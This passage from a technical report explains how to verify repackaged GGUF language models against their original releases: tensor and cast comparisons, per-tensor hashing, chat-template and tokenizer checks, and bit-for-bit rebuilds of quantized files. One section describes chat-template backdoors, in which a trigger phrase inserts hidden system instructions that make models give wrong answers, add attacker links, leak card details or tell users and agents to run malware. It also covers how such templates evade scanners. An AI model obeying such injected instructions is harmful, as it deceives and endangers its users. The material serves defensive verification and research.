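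*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026), a study of quantized models in Ollama's library, reports the same difference in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Two of Qwen's own GGUF files each had 435 tensors, including a separate output tensor, while Ollama's files had 434. Both counts can be legitimate, but a comparison that loops over only one file's tensors could miss the extra one.

Missing tensors also have ordinary explanations. An older version of llama.cpp's converter, *convert hf to gguf*, leaves out stored buffers that a program can recalculate, such as rotary frequencies. Other omissions remove part of the model. Some releases include an auxiliary head, such as one that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up generation. Transformers' standard loading function creates only the tensors that the chosen model class has a place for, so, according to *Does this pack keep what it claims?*, such a head may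 never reach the quantizer. The model still loads and answers correctly without it.

A tensor can also be present without having any effect. Some models have "indexer" tensors, which select the earlier tokens that attention should consider. In February 2026, llama.cpp contributor ngxson suggested keeping a model's indexer tensors in GGUF files before llama.cpp could use them. Whether a file has these tensors may then depend only on the converter's version. In other cases, the weights are intact but the configuration is wrong. If a repackager leaves a module at full precision without declaring this in the configuration, the checking tool predicts that the runtime will look for quantized weights, fail to find them and fill the module with random numbers. A tensor comparison would still pass the file.

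### Exact and inexact casts

A cast converts numbers to another format. It can lose information if the new format has a smaller range or fewer significant digits.

| Cast | When it is exact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 to FP32 | Always | It adds 16 zero bits to the end of each number |
| FP16 to FP32 | Always | FP32 has more exponent bits and more fraction bits |
| BF16 to FP16 | For zero and all magnitudes from about 0.0000076 to 65,280 | FP16 has a longer fraction but a narrower range |
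| FP16 to BF16 | If the last three fraction bits are zero | The fraction shrinks from ten bits to seven |
| FP32 to BF16 | If the last 16 bits are zero | The fraction shrinks from 23 bits to seven |
| FP32 to FP16 | If the last 13 fraction bits are zero and the number is in FP16's normal range | The fraction shrinks from 23 bits to ten |
| FP8 with scales to BF16 | If every scale is a power of two and the results stay in range | Other scales usually produce more digits than BF16 can hold |

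The cast from BF16 to FP16 matters most for GGUF, since developers mostly release BF16 weights and repackagers often publish an FP16 version. The largest BF16 number below FP16's limit of 65,504 is 65,280, and the next one, 65,536, becomes infinity in FP16. Trained weights are rarely that large, and a verifier can easily search a file for infinities.

Converting BF16 to FP16 is more likely to alter very small values than very large ones. FP16 keeps full precision down to 2⁻¹⁴, about 0.00006, and below that its numbers are evenly spaced, 2⁻²⁴ apart. BF16 numbers have few enough digits to fit exactly down to 2⁻¹⁷, about 0.0000076. Smaller ones may be rounded, and those of 2⁻²⁵ (0.00000003) or less become zero. The rounding error is never more than 2⁻²⁵, which is tiny next to typical weights, but the rounded values no longer match the originals exactly.

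Casting a random FP32 number to BF16 preserves its exact value only about once in 65,536 times. However, some FP32 releases contain BF16 numbers stored in FP32. The last 16 bits of every weight are then zero, so the cast back to BF16 is exact.

Suppose an FP8 code stands for 1.125. With a scale of 0.25, the weight is 0.28125, which BF16 holds exactly. With a scale of 0.3, the weight is 0.3375, which rounds to about 0.33789 in BF16.

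A verifier can still check an inexact cast by performing it on the original weights and comparing the results bit for bit. A match shows that the repackager cast the weights faithfully, though not that the values are the same as the originals. The verifier has to know the rounding rule, because different rules can give different bits. Rounding 0.1 from FP32 to the nearest BF16 number gives the bytes 3DCD, but a program that cuts off the last 16 bits gets 3DCC.

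An unquantized file can mix formats too. llama.cpp's converter keeps one-dimensional tensors, such as normalization weights, in FP32 even in an FP16 file. Repackagers also make their own exceptions. For example, danielhanchen, who publishes quantized models, converted one tensor in the image and audio part of Gemma 4 12B from FP16 to FP32. The weights fit into FP16, but sums computed from them could overflow.

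### Hashing each tensor

Hashing each tensor separately allows two files to be compared without having both in the same place. llama.cpp includes a program for this, *llama-gguf-hash*. According to its guide, the program ignores the metadata and hashes the data of each tensor, then the data of all tensors together. It can save the hashes as a list, called a manifest, and check another copy against it. The default hash, xxh64, is fast but suitable only for detecting accidental errors, so checking for tampering requires the SHA-256 option.

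The program's source code, llama.cpp's *gguf-hash.cpp*, shows some limits:

- The hash covers a tensor's raw bytes but not its name, shape or number format. If someone relabels a BF16 tensor as FP16, its values change but its hash stays the same.
- The program looks up each tensor under the file's name as well as its own. After someone renames the file, it finds no matching entries.
- It goes through the tensors in the file under test, so it never looks up the manifest entry of a tensor that someone has removed. Only the combined hash changes.
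- The combined hash takes tensors in file order, so two files with the same tensors in a different order get different results.

Patodiya rebuilt models from Ollama's library and planned to check them by hashing their tensors in file order. At first, this check reported every rebuilt file as different from the published one because the tensors were in a different order. Patodiya then compared each tensor's type, shape and bytes, ignoring order and metadata. All 434 tensors matched in each of the four Qwen2.5-Coder-3B files. The same kind of comparison also showed that Ollama's Phi-3.5 file had the same tensors as a Hugging Face upload with an unrelated name and a different file hash.

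A more reliable fingerprint has one line per tensor with its name, number format, shape and SHA-256 hash. Sorting the lines by name and hashing the list gives a single value that doesn't depend on file order or sharding. To compare safetensors with GGUF, the verifier has to complete steps 2 to 5 of the procedure before hashing. llama.cpp's program can't do this because it reads only GGUF.

Tensors with different hashes can still hold the same values. Liu and Tsai quantized a model to 8 bits on an ARM processor and on an x86 one, and found that one tensor's bytes differed between the resulting files. The differences were all in blocks of zeros, which the two processors encoded differently but which decoded to the same values. After a hash mismatch, decoding both versions of the tensor and comparing the numbers shows whether the values differ.

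### Running the converter again

A verifier can avoid most of the procedure by running the same converter on the original release and comparing its output with the published file. Liu and Tsai did this for one repository, bartowski's GGUF repackaging of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They converted a specific revision of Qwen's safetensors files and model card with the llama.cpp release named on bartowski's page. The output matched the published FP16 file bit for bit, including the metadata, and a second run gave the same result.

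Liu and Tsai also tried a much newer version of the converter. It produced the same tensors but different metadata, so a whole-file hash would have failed while per-tensor hashes passed. For this model, a verifier who only wants to check the weights doesn't need the exact converter version. They tested the step on only this one repository, and Qwen2.5 is an easy case because Hugging Face's code has no rearrangements to undo for Qwen models without experts.

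The match between the two conversions proves that the FP16 file was faithfully derived. It doesn't prove that the values are identical to Qwen's, because Qwen released the model in BF16. If any weights were too small to cast exactly to FP16, both conversions would have rounded them the same way. Converting the FP16 and BF16 weights to FP32 and comparing them would show whether any values differ.

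Running the converter again can't reveal a bug in the converter. Before llama.cpp fixed its NVFP4 conversion, a second run with the same version would have left the query and key rows in the same wrong order and matched the broken file exactly. The tensor comparison catches such a bug if the verifier works out the row order independently. Comparing outputs can catch it too. llama.cpp's *Model Conversion Example*, a guide for people who add new models, has them compare the converted model's next-token scores with the original's.

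## Chat templates, tokenizers and other contents besides weights

A GGUF file can pass every tensor comparison and still behave differently from the original release, because the program that runs the model also reads the chat template, tokenizer and settings from the file. Two community files of DeepSeek's coding model, deepseek-coder-6.7B, had no chat template. When Patodiya tested them, they solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks. With a template for the model's documented format, the same files solved 98 and 101.

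When a file has no template, Ollama uses a generic one. These models were trained on a different format, so they often failed to stop after an answer and continued with made-up turns of the conversation. In the full test, 87% and 96% of the answers ran to the length limit.

### What a GGUF file holds besides tensors

A GGUF file starts with a short header and a table of named metadata values. A list of the tensors comes next, then some padding, then the weights. The developer's safetensors release usually has most of the same information in separate files:

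| Part of the GGUF file | What it affects | Usual place in the original release |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | How a conversation becomes the model's input text | tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja |
| Tokenizer data | How that text divides into tokens | tokenizer.json |
| Architecture settings | Number of layers and heads, constants used in the calculations | config.json |
| Sampling defaults | How much randomness goes into choosing each token | generation_config.json |
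| Name, license, quantization label | Normally nothing in the output | Model card |
| Bytes after the last tensor | Nothing, since programs do not read them | None |

The chat template is a small program, usually written in the templating language Jinja2. It joins a list of messages into one text, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Each input message is labeled as coming from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user or the model. The runtime runs the template before every reply.

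Düzgün notes that llama.cpp and similar programs run templates in a restricted engine, so a template can't execute commands on the computer. It can still add any text to the conversation without the user seeing it in the chat window. Models are trained to give system messages priority, so an instruction added to the system message has a strong effect.

### Template backdoors in experiments

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this attack in July 2025. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues tested it on 18 models from seven families, adding fewer than ten lines to each template. If the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, these lines put a hidden instruction ahead of the system prompt. Otherwise, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original.

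In one experiment the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each combination of template (original or altered) and prompt (with or without the phrase). The altered template and the phrase together cut average accuracy from 90% to 15%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 97% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B still answered 68% correctly. When triggered, Llama-3.1-8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia. In the other conditions, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average.

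Another hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so in 90% of triggered answers when the address was to be visible, 81% when it was to be in a hidden comment, and 67% when it was to be encoded. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three models in four inference programs and found average differences of under 5%, as expected when every program passes the same text to the model.

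The attack also worked on agents, models that can use tools. A web-browsing agent with an altered template sent a test customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached a checkout page, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the altered template achieved the attacker's goal in 61% of triggered tasks for one model and 69% for another. The rate for Qwen3-8B was 19%. The attack often failed on that model because it ran out of tokens while reasoning or its reasoning covered only the user's task.

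In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) relied on the model to detect the trigger. Their template always adds an instruction to the system prompt, such as to assign a particular label to any sentence containing a certain word. They tested six open models on five text-classification datasets. With a word as the trigger, Llama-3.1-70B gave the attacker's label in over 99% of cases on three datasets and 94% on a fourth. On Amazon product reviews it did so in only 36%, against about 17% without an attack. On one sentiment dataset, Phi-3.5 gave the attacker's label less often than it would have by chance. Accuracy on ordinary inputs mostly held up, but Mistral-Small's accuracy at recognizing spam fell from 77% to 52%.

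Both groups report that Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag their altered templates. Wang and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check 40 altered templates, five times each. It classified a template as malicious in only 15 of the 200 checks, and it missed 35 of the templates all five times. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model may do better.

### The November 2026 attacks on Hugging Face

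Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found template attacks in five malicious repositories from two accounts. Together, the repositories had 2,428 downloads by the next day. All five offered "uncensored" models, altered to weaken or remove their safety training.

Two of the repositories, with 1,946 of the downloads, had a Windows trojan stored after the last tensor. Programs such as llama.cpp ignore this part of the file, so the models ran normally. The altered template added a system message instructing the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. When run, the command extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. According to Cornelißen, the trojan can steal stored passwords, record keystrokes and the screen, and mine cryptocurrency.

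The other three repositories targeted agents. When the latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system directive to download and run a script. The attack could succeed only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The attacker behind the trojan uploaded the two files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. Anyone who checked the templates only before the replacement would have found nothing wrong. A list of tensor hashes would not have revealed the change, because llama.cpp's hashing program ignores metadata, including the chat template.

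By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but copies remained on users' computers, and Ollama still offered one of the three agent-targeting files. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected, because download counts don't show how many people downloaded the files, and loading a file did not start the trojan. Hugging Face's virus scan offers limited protection. Cornelißen reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, it covers only files under 2 GB. A model stored at 4.5 bits per weight exceeds that size at about 3.6 billion weights.

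Fogel and colleagues had reported this kind of attack to Hugging Face more than a year earlier, in June 2025. The company replied that it did not consider the behavior a vulnerability in its platform. The makers of LM Studio, a desktop program for running models locally, answered that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

Malicious templates still appear rare. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Düzgün's scan covered 572,184 templates. Five malicious repositories among some 226,000 GGUF repositories is about one in 45,000. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined metadata from about 156,000 GGUF files in early 2026 and found no malicious templates. *Canary*, an undated audit of 185,000 models, reports 24 dangerous templates, of which 20 tried to run code in vulnerable programs and four manipulated the model's output.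 Its clearest example comes from a repository with "test" in its name, so some of the 24 may be experiments.

### Honest differences and repairs

Ordinary edits are much more common than attacks. *ggufdoctor*, a tool for checking GGUF templates, comes with a survey of the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on 3 September 2026, with at most two from each publisher. The survey could compare 185 of them with their source models. In 26 of these (14%), the GGUF file's template produced a different prompt from the source model's template for at least one test conversation. Weighted by downloads, the share was 27%.

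Most of these differences affect tool calling, where the prompt describes functions that the model may use. Twenty of the 26 repositories differed on a tool-calling conversation. Four of those differed on nothing else, so a user who chats without tools would notice no change. One of the four is Qwen's own GGUF release of Qwen2.5-3B, which differs from Qwen's original release.

For 215 repositories there was nothing to compare. In 71 cases the repackager had not named a source model, and in 59 the named model no longer existed on Hugging Face. The source was behind a license agreement in another 23 cases and had no template in 21. The remaining 41 were not chat models.

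A template that differs from the original can be an improvement. According to *ggufdoctor*, repackagers often edit templates to work around a bug in an inference program or to add tool calling. For example, llama.cpp can't parse the division operator "//", so it can't load a template that contains it until someone rewrites the template. Patodiya's experiment with deepseek-coder suggests that a repackager can also repair a model by adding a correct template when the developer published none. The templates may also differ because the developer fixed a bug after the repackager copied the original, in which case the repackaged file is only out of date.

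Fogel and colleagues argue that flagging every difference across a whole platform would produce too many false alarms to be practical, because organizations routinely add their own system prompts and safety rules. Hodgkinson likewise found that differences were generally stylistic or accommodated another program. But the burden is small for one user checking one file. The repackager should explain any difference, and a short note on what changed and why is often enough to let the user check it.

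Tokenizer data can be faulty even if nobody has edited it. In 2024 llama.cpp's maintainers found that many older GGUF files lacked an entry naming the pre-tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into chunks before the tokenizer splits them into tokens. Without the entry, programs used a default that was wrong "in almost all cases". In Patodiya's wider study of the Ollama library, 26 of 305 files still lacked it. Twelve of them were versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B, in which 6% to 8% of the prompt tokens differed, mostly in indentation and spacing. In a short test, 59% of this model's answers were not valid Python, about half of them because of indentation. The tokenizer may well be the cause, but Patodiya left the question open because the other 14 files without the entry worked.

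Quantization labels can also be misleading. Ollama's files of Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B labeled q2_K and q3_K use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight. The model's rows of 896 weights do not divide evenly into the groups of 256 that these formats require, so the quantizer fell back to 4-bit types for 96 to 144 of the 169 weight matrices and stored others at higher precision. Nobody tampered with these files, but a user who chose q2_K to save memory would get a larger model than the label suggests, and a researcher who used it to study 2-bit quantization would be testing a model with higher precision.

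### Checking the template

A verifier should check the chat template inside the downloaded file, because Pillar Security showed that a repository can display a clean template online while its GGUF file contains a different one. The template is stored in the file's metadata under "tokenizer.chat_template". Hodgkinson also found separate entries for tool use and for the start of replies, so a verifier should extract every entry whose name begins with that string. Because the metadata comes before the weights, Hodgkinson needed only about the first 20 megabytes of each file.

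The simplest check is to compare the template's text with the developer's, at the revision the repackager used. If the two are identical, they behave the same way in the same program. If they differ, a line-by-line comparison shows what the repackager changed. Fogel and colleagues recommend looking for a loop over the messages, a check for a particular string in the user's text, and system text that depends on that check. Each has legitimate uses, but the combination is suspicious. An attacker can disguise the combination, for instance by encoding the trigger string.

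Rendering both templates on the same conversations helps separate cosmetic edits from those that change the model's input. *ggufdoctor* does this with ten conversations, which cover multiple turns, a system message, tool calls and switches for the model's reasoning mode. This would reveal the backdoor in Wang and colleagues' template, which adds its instruction to every conversation. It would probably miss the one from Fogel and colleagues, because their template produces identical text until the trigger appears, and a fixed set of test conversations is unlikely to contain the trigger. When the templates' texts differ, a reviewer therefore still needs to read the changed lines, even if the renderings match.

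A user can also bypass the file's template. ThreatRoundup advises starting llama.cpp with a separate, reviewed template, and the developer's own is the natural choice unless it has a known bug. When Ollama imports a GGUF file whose template closely resembles one on its list, it substitutes one of its own 19 templates by default. The template that runs may differ from both the repackager's and the developer's.

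### Checking the tokenizer, tensor types and file length

To check the tokenizer, a verifier runs the same texts through the developer's tokenizer and the one in the GGUF file. The two resulting lists of token numbers should match exactly. The texts should include indented code, numbers, several languages and the markers that the chat template uses. *ggufdoctor* also checks that each marker exists in the vocabulary as a single token. Otherwise, the tokenizer breaks the marker into ordinary text that the model may not recognize.

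One common difference, a duplicate beginning-of-text token, comes from the test itself. The template and the tokenizer may each add this token. llama.cpp removes the duplicate, but a verifier who renders the template and then tokenizes the result separately can end up with both.

The architecture settings and sampling defaults are few enough to compare one by one. Output tests may miss differences in sampling defaults. Patodiya's rebuilt Qwen files had different defaults from Ollama's but gave byte-identical answers on 15 tasks, because the test used its own sampling options.

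A verifier checks a quantization label by comparing the tensor types in the file's header with the label's usual recipe and calculating the average bits per weight.

The header also gives the length the file should have:

expected end = start of the weight data + end of the farthest tensor within that data

Apart from a little padding, anything beyond that point is unexplained. The trojan took up about 11.5 megabytes before compression, which would be 0.2% of a 5-gigabyte model, so the file size alone would not look odd. Searching the end of the file for a program is less reliable than this calculation, because one of the two files had half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, and the other held the trojan compressed, without the usual signature of a Windows program. Safetensors files do not have this problem, because the standard loader rejects any file that its tensors do not fill exactly.

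## Rebuilding a quantized file and comparing it bit for bit

Quantization replaces the numbers in a model's tensors, so comparing tensors with the original release can verify a repackaged model only up to the last file before quantization. To check the quantized tensors, a verifier can quantize the same source again and compare the result with the published file bit for bit. This check, called re-derivation, can detect a change to a single quantized value.

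The idea comes from reproducible builds, in which independent parties compile a program from its source code and check that the result matches the published file byte for byte. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in Debian 12, a version of the Linux operating system, pass such a test. Many differences between software builds were incidental, such as timestamps and file paths, and developers could remove them, but when two people honestly quantize the same model and get different files, the difference is usually in the weights.

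### The five inputs

For a rebuild, a verifier has to collect the five inputs introduced earlier:

| Input | Where a verifier can get it |
|---|---|
| Source weights | The repackager's unquantized GGUF file, or a new conversion of the original release |
| Recipe | The tensor types listed in the published file's header |
| Importance matrix | A separate file, if the repackager has published it |
| Contents besides weights | The published file's metadata |
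| Build environment | Sometimes a llama.cpp release named on the model card, and trial and error for the rest |

The rebuild copies the recipe and the metadata from the file under test. The recipe determines only the type of each tensor, and the rebuild calculates every scale and code from the source weights, so an edited code still shows up as a difference. The comparison does not detect bad choices in the copied parts. A repackager could assign 2-bit types to the tensors that most need precision, or add a malicious chat template, and the rebuild would reproduce either.

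### What a match and a mismatch prove

A match proves that nobody edited the weights during or after quantization, because running the quantizer on the same inputs without tampering produces the same bytes. The proof is equally good whether the verifier found the build environment in a record or guessed it.

A matching rebuild doesn't show that the inputs are trustworthy, and the repackager often supplies the unquantized file, the importance matrix and the metadata. A verifier can compare the unquantized file with the original release and read the chat template in the metadata, but a rebuild cannot show whether someone chose the importance matrix with bad intent.

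A mismatch proves tampering only if every honest run gives the same bytes. Suppose honest quantization of a model can produce three different files, depending on the compiler and processor. If a verifier builds one of them and the published file differs, the verifier can't tell whether the published file is another honest output or has been altered. Rebuilding in all three environments would show which it is, but only if the verifier knows that no other honest output is possible.

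The comparison also works on individual tensors. If 300 of a file's 335 tensors match, nobody altered those 300, and only the other 35 remain in question.

### The trial on published files

In October 2026, Liu and Tsai reported a trial on four repositories from one repackager, bartowski. Three contain small Qwen3.5 models quantized with llama.cpp release b9222. The fourth contains Qwen2.5-7B, quantized with the much older release b3772. Each repository includes an unquantized GGUF file, the importance matrix, and files labeled Q4_K_M and Q8_0, and each model card names the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai also tested the IBM Granite model mentioned earlier, which bartowski had quantized with a newer release, b10603.

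They first used only the information on the card: the named release, the published importance matrix and the standard preset for the label. They then added the recipe from the published file's header. On ARM they also compared a default build of llama.cpp with one that turned off floating-point contraction, a compiler optimization explained below. They compared the SHA-256 hashes of the tensors and ignored the metadata, because the quantizer records the matrix's local path there.

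The table gives the number of tensors that matched.

| Model and file | Tensors | x86, card only | x86, with recipe | ARM default, with recipe | ARM without contraction, with recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
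| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, Q4_K_M | 363 | 263 | 363 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Granite-4.2-3B, Q8_0 | 363 | 363 | 363 | Not tested | Not tested |

None of the Q4_K_M files could be reproduced from the card alone. With the recipe and the right contraction setting, seven of the eight Qwen files matched completely on x86 and five on ARM. The two extra failures on ARM were the Q8_0 files of the two smallest models. Each had one tensor with the harmless difference in blocks of zeros described earlier.

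The recipe mattered most for the Qwen3.5 models, which are hybrids in which some layers keep a running state instead of using standard attention. Bartowski had left the tensors for that state in FP32 and given some others more bits than the preset does. In all, 75 to 100 tensors per Q4_K_M file had a type the preset would not have chosen. For the 0.8B model, Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 quantized versions bartowski had published. None matched when they used only the named type, but all 23 matched on x86 once they supplied the recipe.

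None of the six builds tested reproduced the Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-7B exactly. Release b3772 compiles its quantization code for the exact type of processor in the machine that builds it, so the result can depend on the repackager's computer. The best build matched 170 of the 339 tensors, but 141 of the model's tensors are normalization and bias tensors, which the quantizer leaves unquantized. The best build therefore reproduced only about 29 of the 198 quantized tensors, and a build that matches 141 tensors has probably reproduced none of them.

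Such a mismatch does not prove tampering. Liu and Tsai quantized a smaller model from the same release, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to Q4_K_M in four environments and got three different outputs, none of which matched the published file. None of the three had been tampered with, so the published file could easily be a fourth legitimate output.

All these repositories come from one repackager, who publishes more information than most. The largest model has about 7 billion weights. The trial shows that third parties can rebuild some published files exactly, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed with other repackagers' files. None of the 198 popular repositories in Liu and Tsai's wider census recorded its build environment.

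### How floating-point contraction changes the codes

A computer normally rounds the result of every floating-point operation. To calculate a × b + c, it can multiply, round, add and round again. Many processors can also do the whole calculation in one operation, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds only at the end. Replacing the separate operations with the fused one is called floating-point contraction, and the compiler decides whether to do it.

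The extra rounding can change which scale the search chooses for a block. Suppose a program keeps three significant digits and the best scale so far has an error of 1.03. The program calculates a new candidate's error as 1.01 × 1.01 + 0.00492.

- With separate operations, the product 1.0201 rounds to 1.02. Adding 0.00492 gives 1.02492, which rounds to 1.02. This is less than 1.03, so the program switches to the new scale.
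- With a fused operation, the exact result is 1.02502, which rounds to 1.03. This is no improvement, so the program keeps the old scale.

The two scales fit the block about equally well, but they are different numbers in the file. Some weights near the midpoint between two codes also get a different code.

On ARM, the Clang compiler combines a multiplication and an addition into one fused operation by default. A standard x86 build does not, because it also has to run on older processors that lack that operation. The same release of llama.cpp can therefore produce different files on an Apple laptop and a typical x86 machine.

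Liu and Tsai tested this with release b10448. They quantized one FP16 file of Qwen2.5-1.5B to four types on both kinds of processor. Repeating a run ten times with the same program on the same machine always gave the same hash. Default builds gave different Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS files on the two processors, but the Q8_0 files matched because that type has no scale search. With contraction off, all four types matched.

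The Q4_K_M files from the default builds had identical metadata but differed in about one in 800 of the bytes that hold scales and one in 2,900 of the bytes that hold codes. Between files from ARM builds with and without contraction, the share of differing bytes grew with model size across models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights.

### The one-flag remedy and its status

The compiler option "-ffp-contract=off" turns off floating-point contraction. In July 2026 the developer theadamdanielsson opened llama.cpp pull request 25353, which would apply the option to the quantization code by default. Liu and Tsai reproduced the problem reported with the request and confirmed that the option fixes it on their two platforms.

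The option barely reduces quality. The 1.5-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 10.744 when quantized with contraction and 10.750 without it, an increase of 0.06%. The difference of 0.006 had a standard error of 0.005, so it is indistinguishable from zero. This measurement covers one model, one quantization type and one text collection, but the pull request also reports practically unchanged perplexity.

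Liu and Tsai last report the request as still open in September 2026. ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026) announced a major new version of the project on 13 November. A verifier should therefore check the compiler settings of the release being used, and can set the option manually in any case. Even if the option becomes the default, files from earlier builds will still need the old setting.

### Why the importance matrix has to be supplied

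Many repackagers compute the importance matrix from a public text, so a verifier can try to recompute it. Liu and Tsai did this for Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the same unquantized model, the same text and the llama.cpp release named on the card. The new matrix had the same 186 entries as the published one, with the same token counts, but no entry had exactly the same values.

The differences were typically about one part in 18,000. They probably arise because different processors and programs group long sums differently, which can change the rounding. Each importance value is an average over many tokens, and the inputs to each layer are also the results of long sums. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each addition rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

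The ARM and x86 processors in the test also produced different results from each other, and turning contraction off did not change the ARM result. Liu and Tsai presume that bartowski computed the sums with a method they did not test.

They then quantized the model with their own importance matrix and kept everything else the same as in the successful rebuild. This changed 141 of the 335 tensors; the wrong contraction setting had changed 142. Such small changes in the importance values should hardly affect the model's quality, but they make a bit-for-bit comparison fail.

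A verifier therefore needs the exact matrix that the repackager used. The matrix is small enough to publish easily. For Llama-3.1-8B, it holds about 1.2 million values and takes up 5 megabytes. Some repackagers already publish theirs, including bartowski and Unsloth, which offers its Qwen3.8-27B matrix for others to test and use.

The quantizer normally records in the file's metadata that it used an importance matrix, but the option "--hide-imatrix" suppresses the record. If a file has no record, it makes sense to try rebuilding it without a matrix first. This worked for the five files from Ollama's library that Patodiya rebuilt from the developers' weights.

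### What ggufpacker attests

Ggufpacker, a tool by the developer who opened the pull request, publishes quantized models in a form others can rebuild. According to Liu and Tsai, it packages the quantization inputs and stores each quantized version as a recipe for producing it. A public automated testing service rebuilds the files on different machines. If the results match bit for bit, the project publishes an attestation that the packaged inputs produce the file.

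The attestation covers only files built with contraction off. For older files, ggufpacker can reproduce Q8_0 versions exactly, but most k-quants need a correction, which is a set of differences that turns the rebuilt file into the published one. Ggufpacker does not attest these files, and an attestation would mean little, because a correction can turn a faithful rebuild into any file, including one with a backdoor.

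An attestation also can't help with a file from another repackager whose inputs are unknown.

### GPTQ, AWQ and other GPU methods

llama.cpp quantizes on the main processor, even in a version that can run models on a graphics processor (GPU). GPTQ and AWQ usually run on GPUs, where exact repetition is less certain. Liu and Tsai did not test these methods, and they suggest that honest runs may not have a unique output.

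A rebuilt file may not match the published one bit for bit. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software give different outputs on different GPUs, even when the program always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports varying outputs from common inference programs even on a user's own hardware. Both works concern text generation, but GPTQ and AWQ also start by running sample text through the model, so similar variation could affect them. A quantizer always processes the same samples, so a repeat on the same machine may well give the same bytes, but a verifier with a different GPU is less likely to get them.

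In GPTQ, a small difference that changes one code can also change codes in later columns through the corrections. In AWQ, small differences would slightly shift the factors that rescale the channels. This would leave most codes unchanged, but change those for weights near a rounding midpoint. If the search produced a different exponent for the factors, much of the tensor could change.

A repackager could in principle publish the statistics from the sample text, as with an importance matrix. These are small for AWQ, but GPTQ needs a number for every pair of columns. For Llama-3.1-8B, those numbers would take about 16 gigabytes in FP32, as much as the BF16 model.

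As a fallback, Liu and Tsai suggest a trusted execution environment, hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The user would then have to trust the hardware and its maker, and the statement would not show that the quantization program works correctly.

### Rebuilding one file

To rebuild a GGUF file, a user can proceed as follows:

1. Read the tensor types and any record of an importance matrix from the file's header. Look on the model card for the source revision and the llama.cpp release.
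2. Download the original release at that revision and convert it to an unquantized GGUF file. If the repackager has published such a file, compare the two.
3. Download the exact importance matrix, if the repackager used one.
4. Compile the named llama.cpp release with contraction off.
5. Run the quantizer with the matrix, assigning each tensor the type listed in the published file.
6. Compare the type, shape and SHA-256 hash of each tensor.
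7. If k-quant tensors differ, try again with contraction on, and on another type of processor if possible.

The exact release matters because llama.cpp changes quickly. It had about 3,100 changes between April and October 2026, according to the release notes of localLLM, a package that includes it. If the model card doesn't name the release, the file's upload date at least narrows the search.

The pattern of mismatches can help identify a missing input. If tensors have different types, the recipe is wrong. If most k-quant tensors differ, the likely cause is the matrix or the build environment. A single differing tensor is more suspicious, since the wrong environment usually affects many tensors at once, but it can still be harmless, as the blocks of zeros were.

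For a model with 7 billion weights, the user needs about 37 gigabytes of disk space: about 14 for the downloaded original release, another 14 for the converted file, and just over 4 each for the published and rebuilt Q4_K_M files. The work does not require a GPU, and quantizing a model of this size typically takes minutes on a desktop computer. Finding the right environment can take much longer, and the search may fail, as it did with Qwen2.5-7B.

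### Quantizing one's own copy

A user who has rebuilt a quantized file can use it instead of the repackager's, so the comparison mainly benefits other people who want to use the published version. Someone who only needs a file for personal use can quantize the original release with any current version of llama.cpp. This is easier than a rebuild because the result doesn't have to match an existing file, so the contraction setting doesn't matter.

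The official guide to llama.cpp's quantizer also mentions GGUF-my-repo, a service on Hugging Face that quantizes models without the user having to install the software. The user then has to trust the service instead of a repackager.

The user does lose the repackager's tuning. The Kaitchup, a newsletter on running models cheaply, noted in June 2026 that the most interesting GGUF files increasingly mix precisions. It recommends AutoScheme, part of the AutoRound tool, which chooses a type for each layer to meet a target average size. Another option is gguf-clone, available on PyPI, which takes a published GGUF file as a template and uses the repackager's importance matrix to quantize the source weights on the user's own machine.

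A matrix is particularly useful at 2 or 3 bits, where Patodiya found that one small coding model failed completely without one. Using the repackager's matrix gives the repackager some influence over the result, but only through one value per column. Computing a new matrix avoids this but requires running the unquantized model on sample text.

Quantizing the model oneself rules out tampering by whoever would otherwise have quantized it, but does not protect against source weights that someone has prepared to misbehave after quantization.

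## How many published files can be rebuilt, and what records would help

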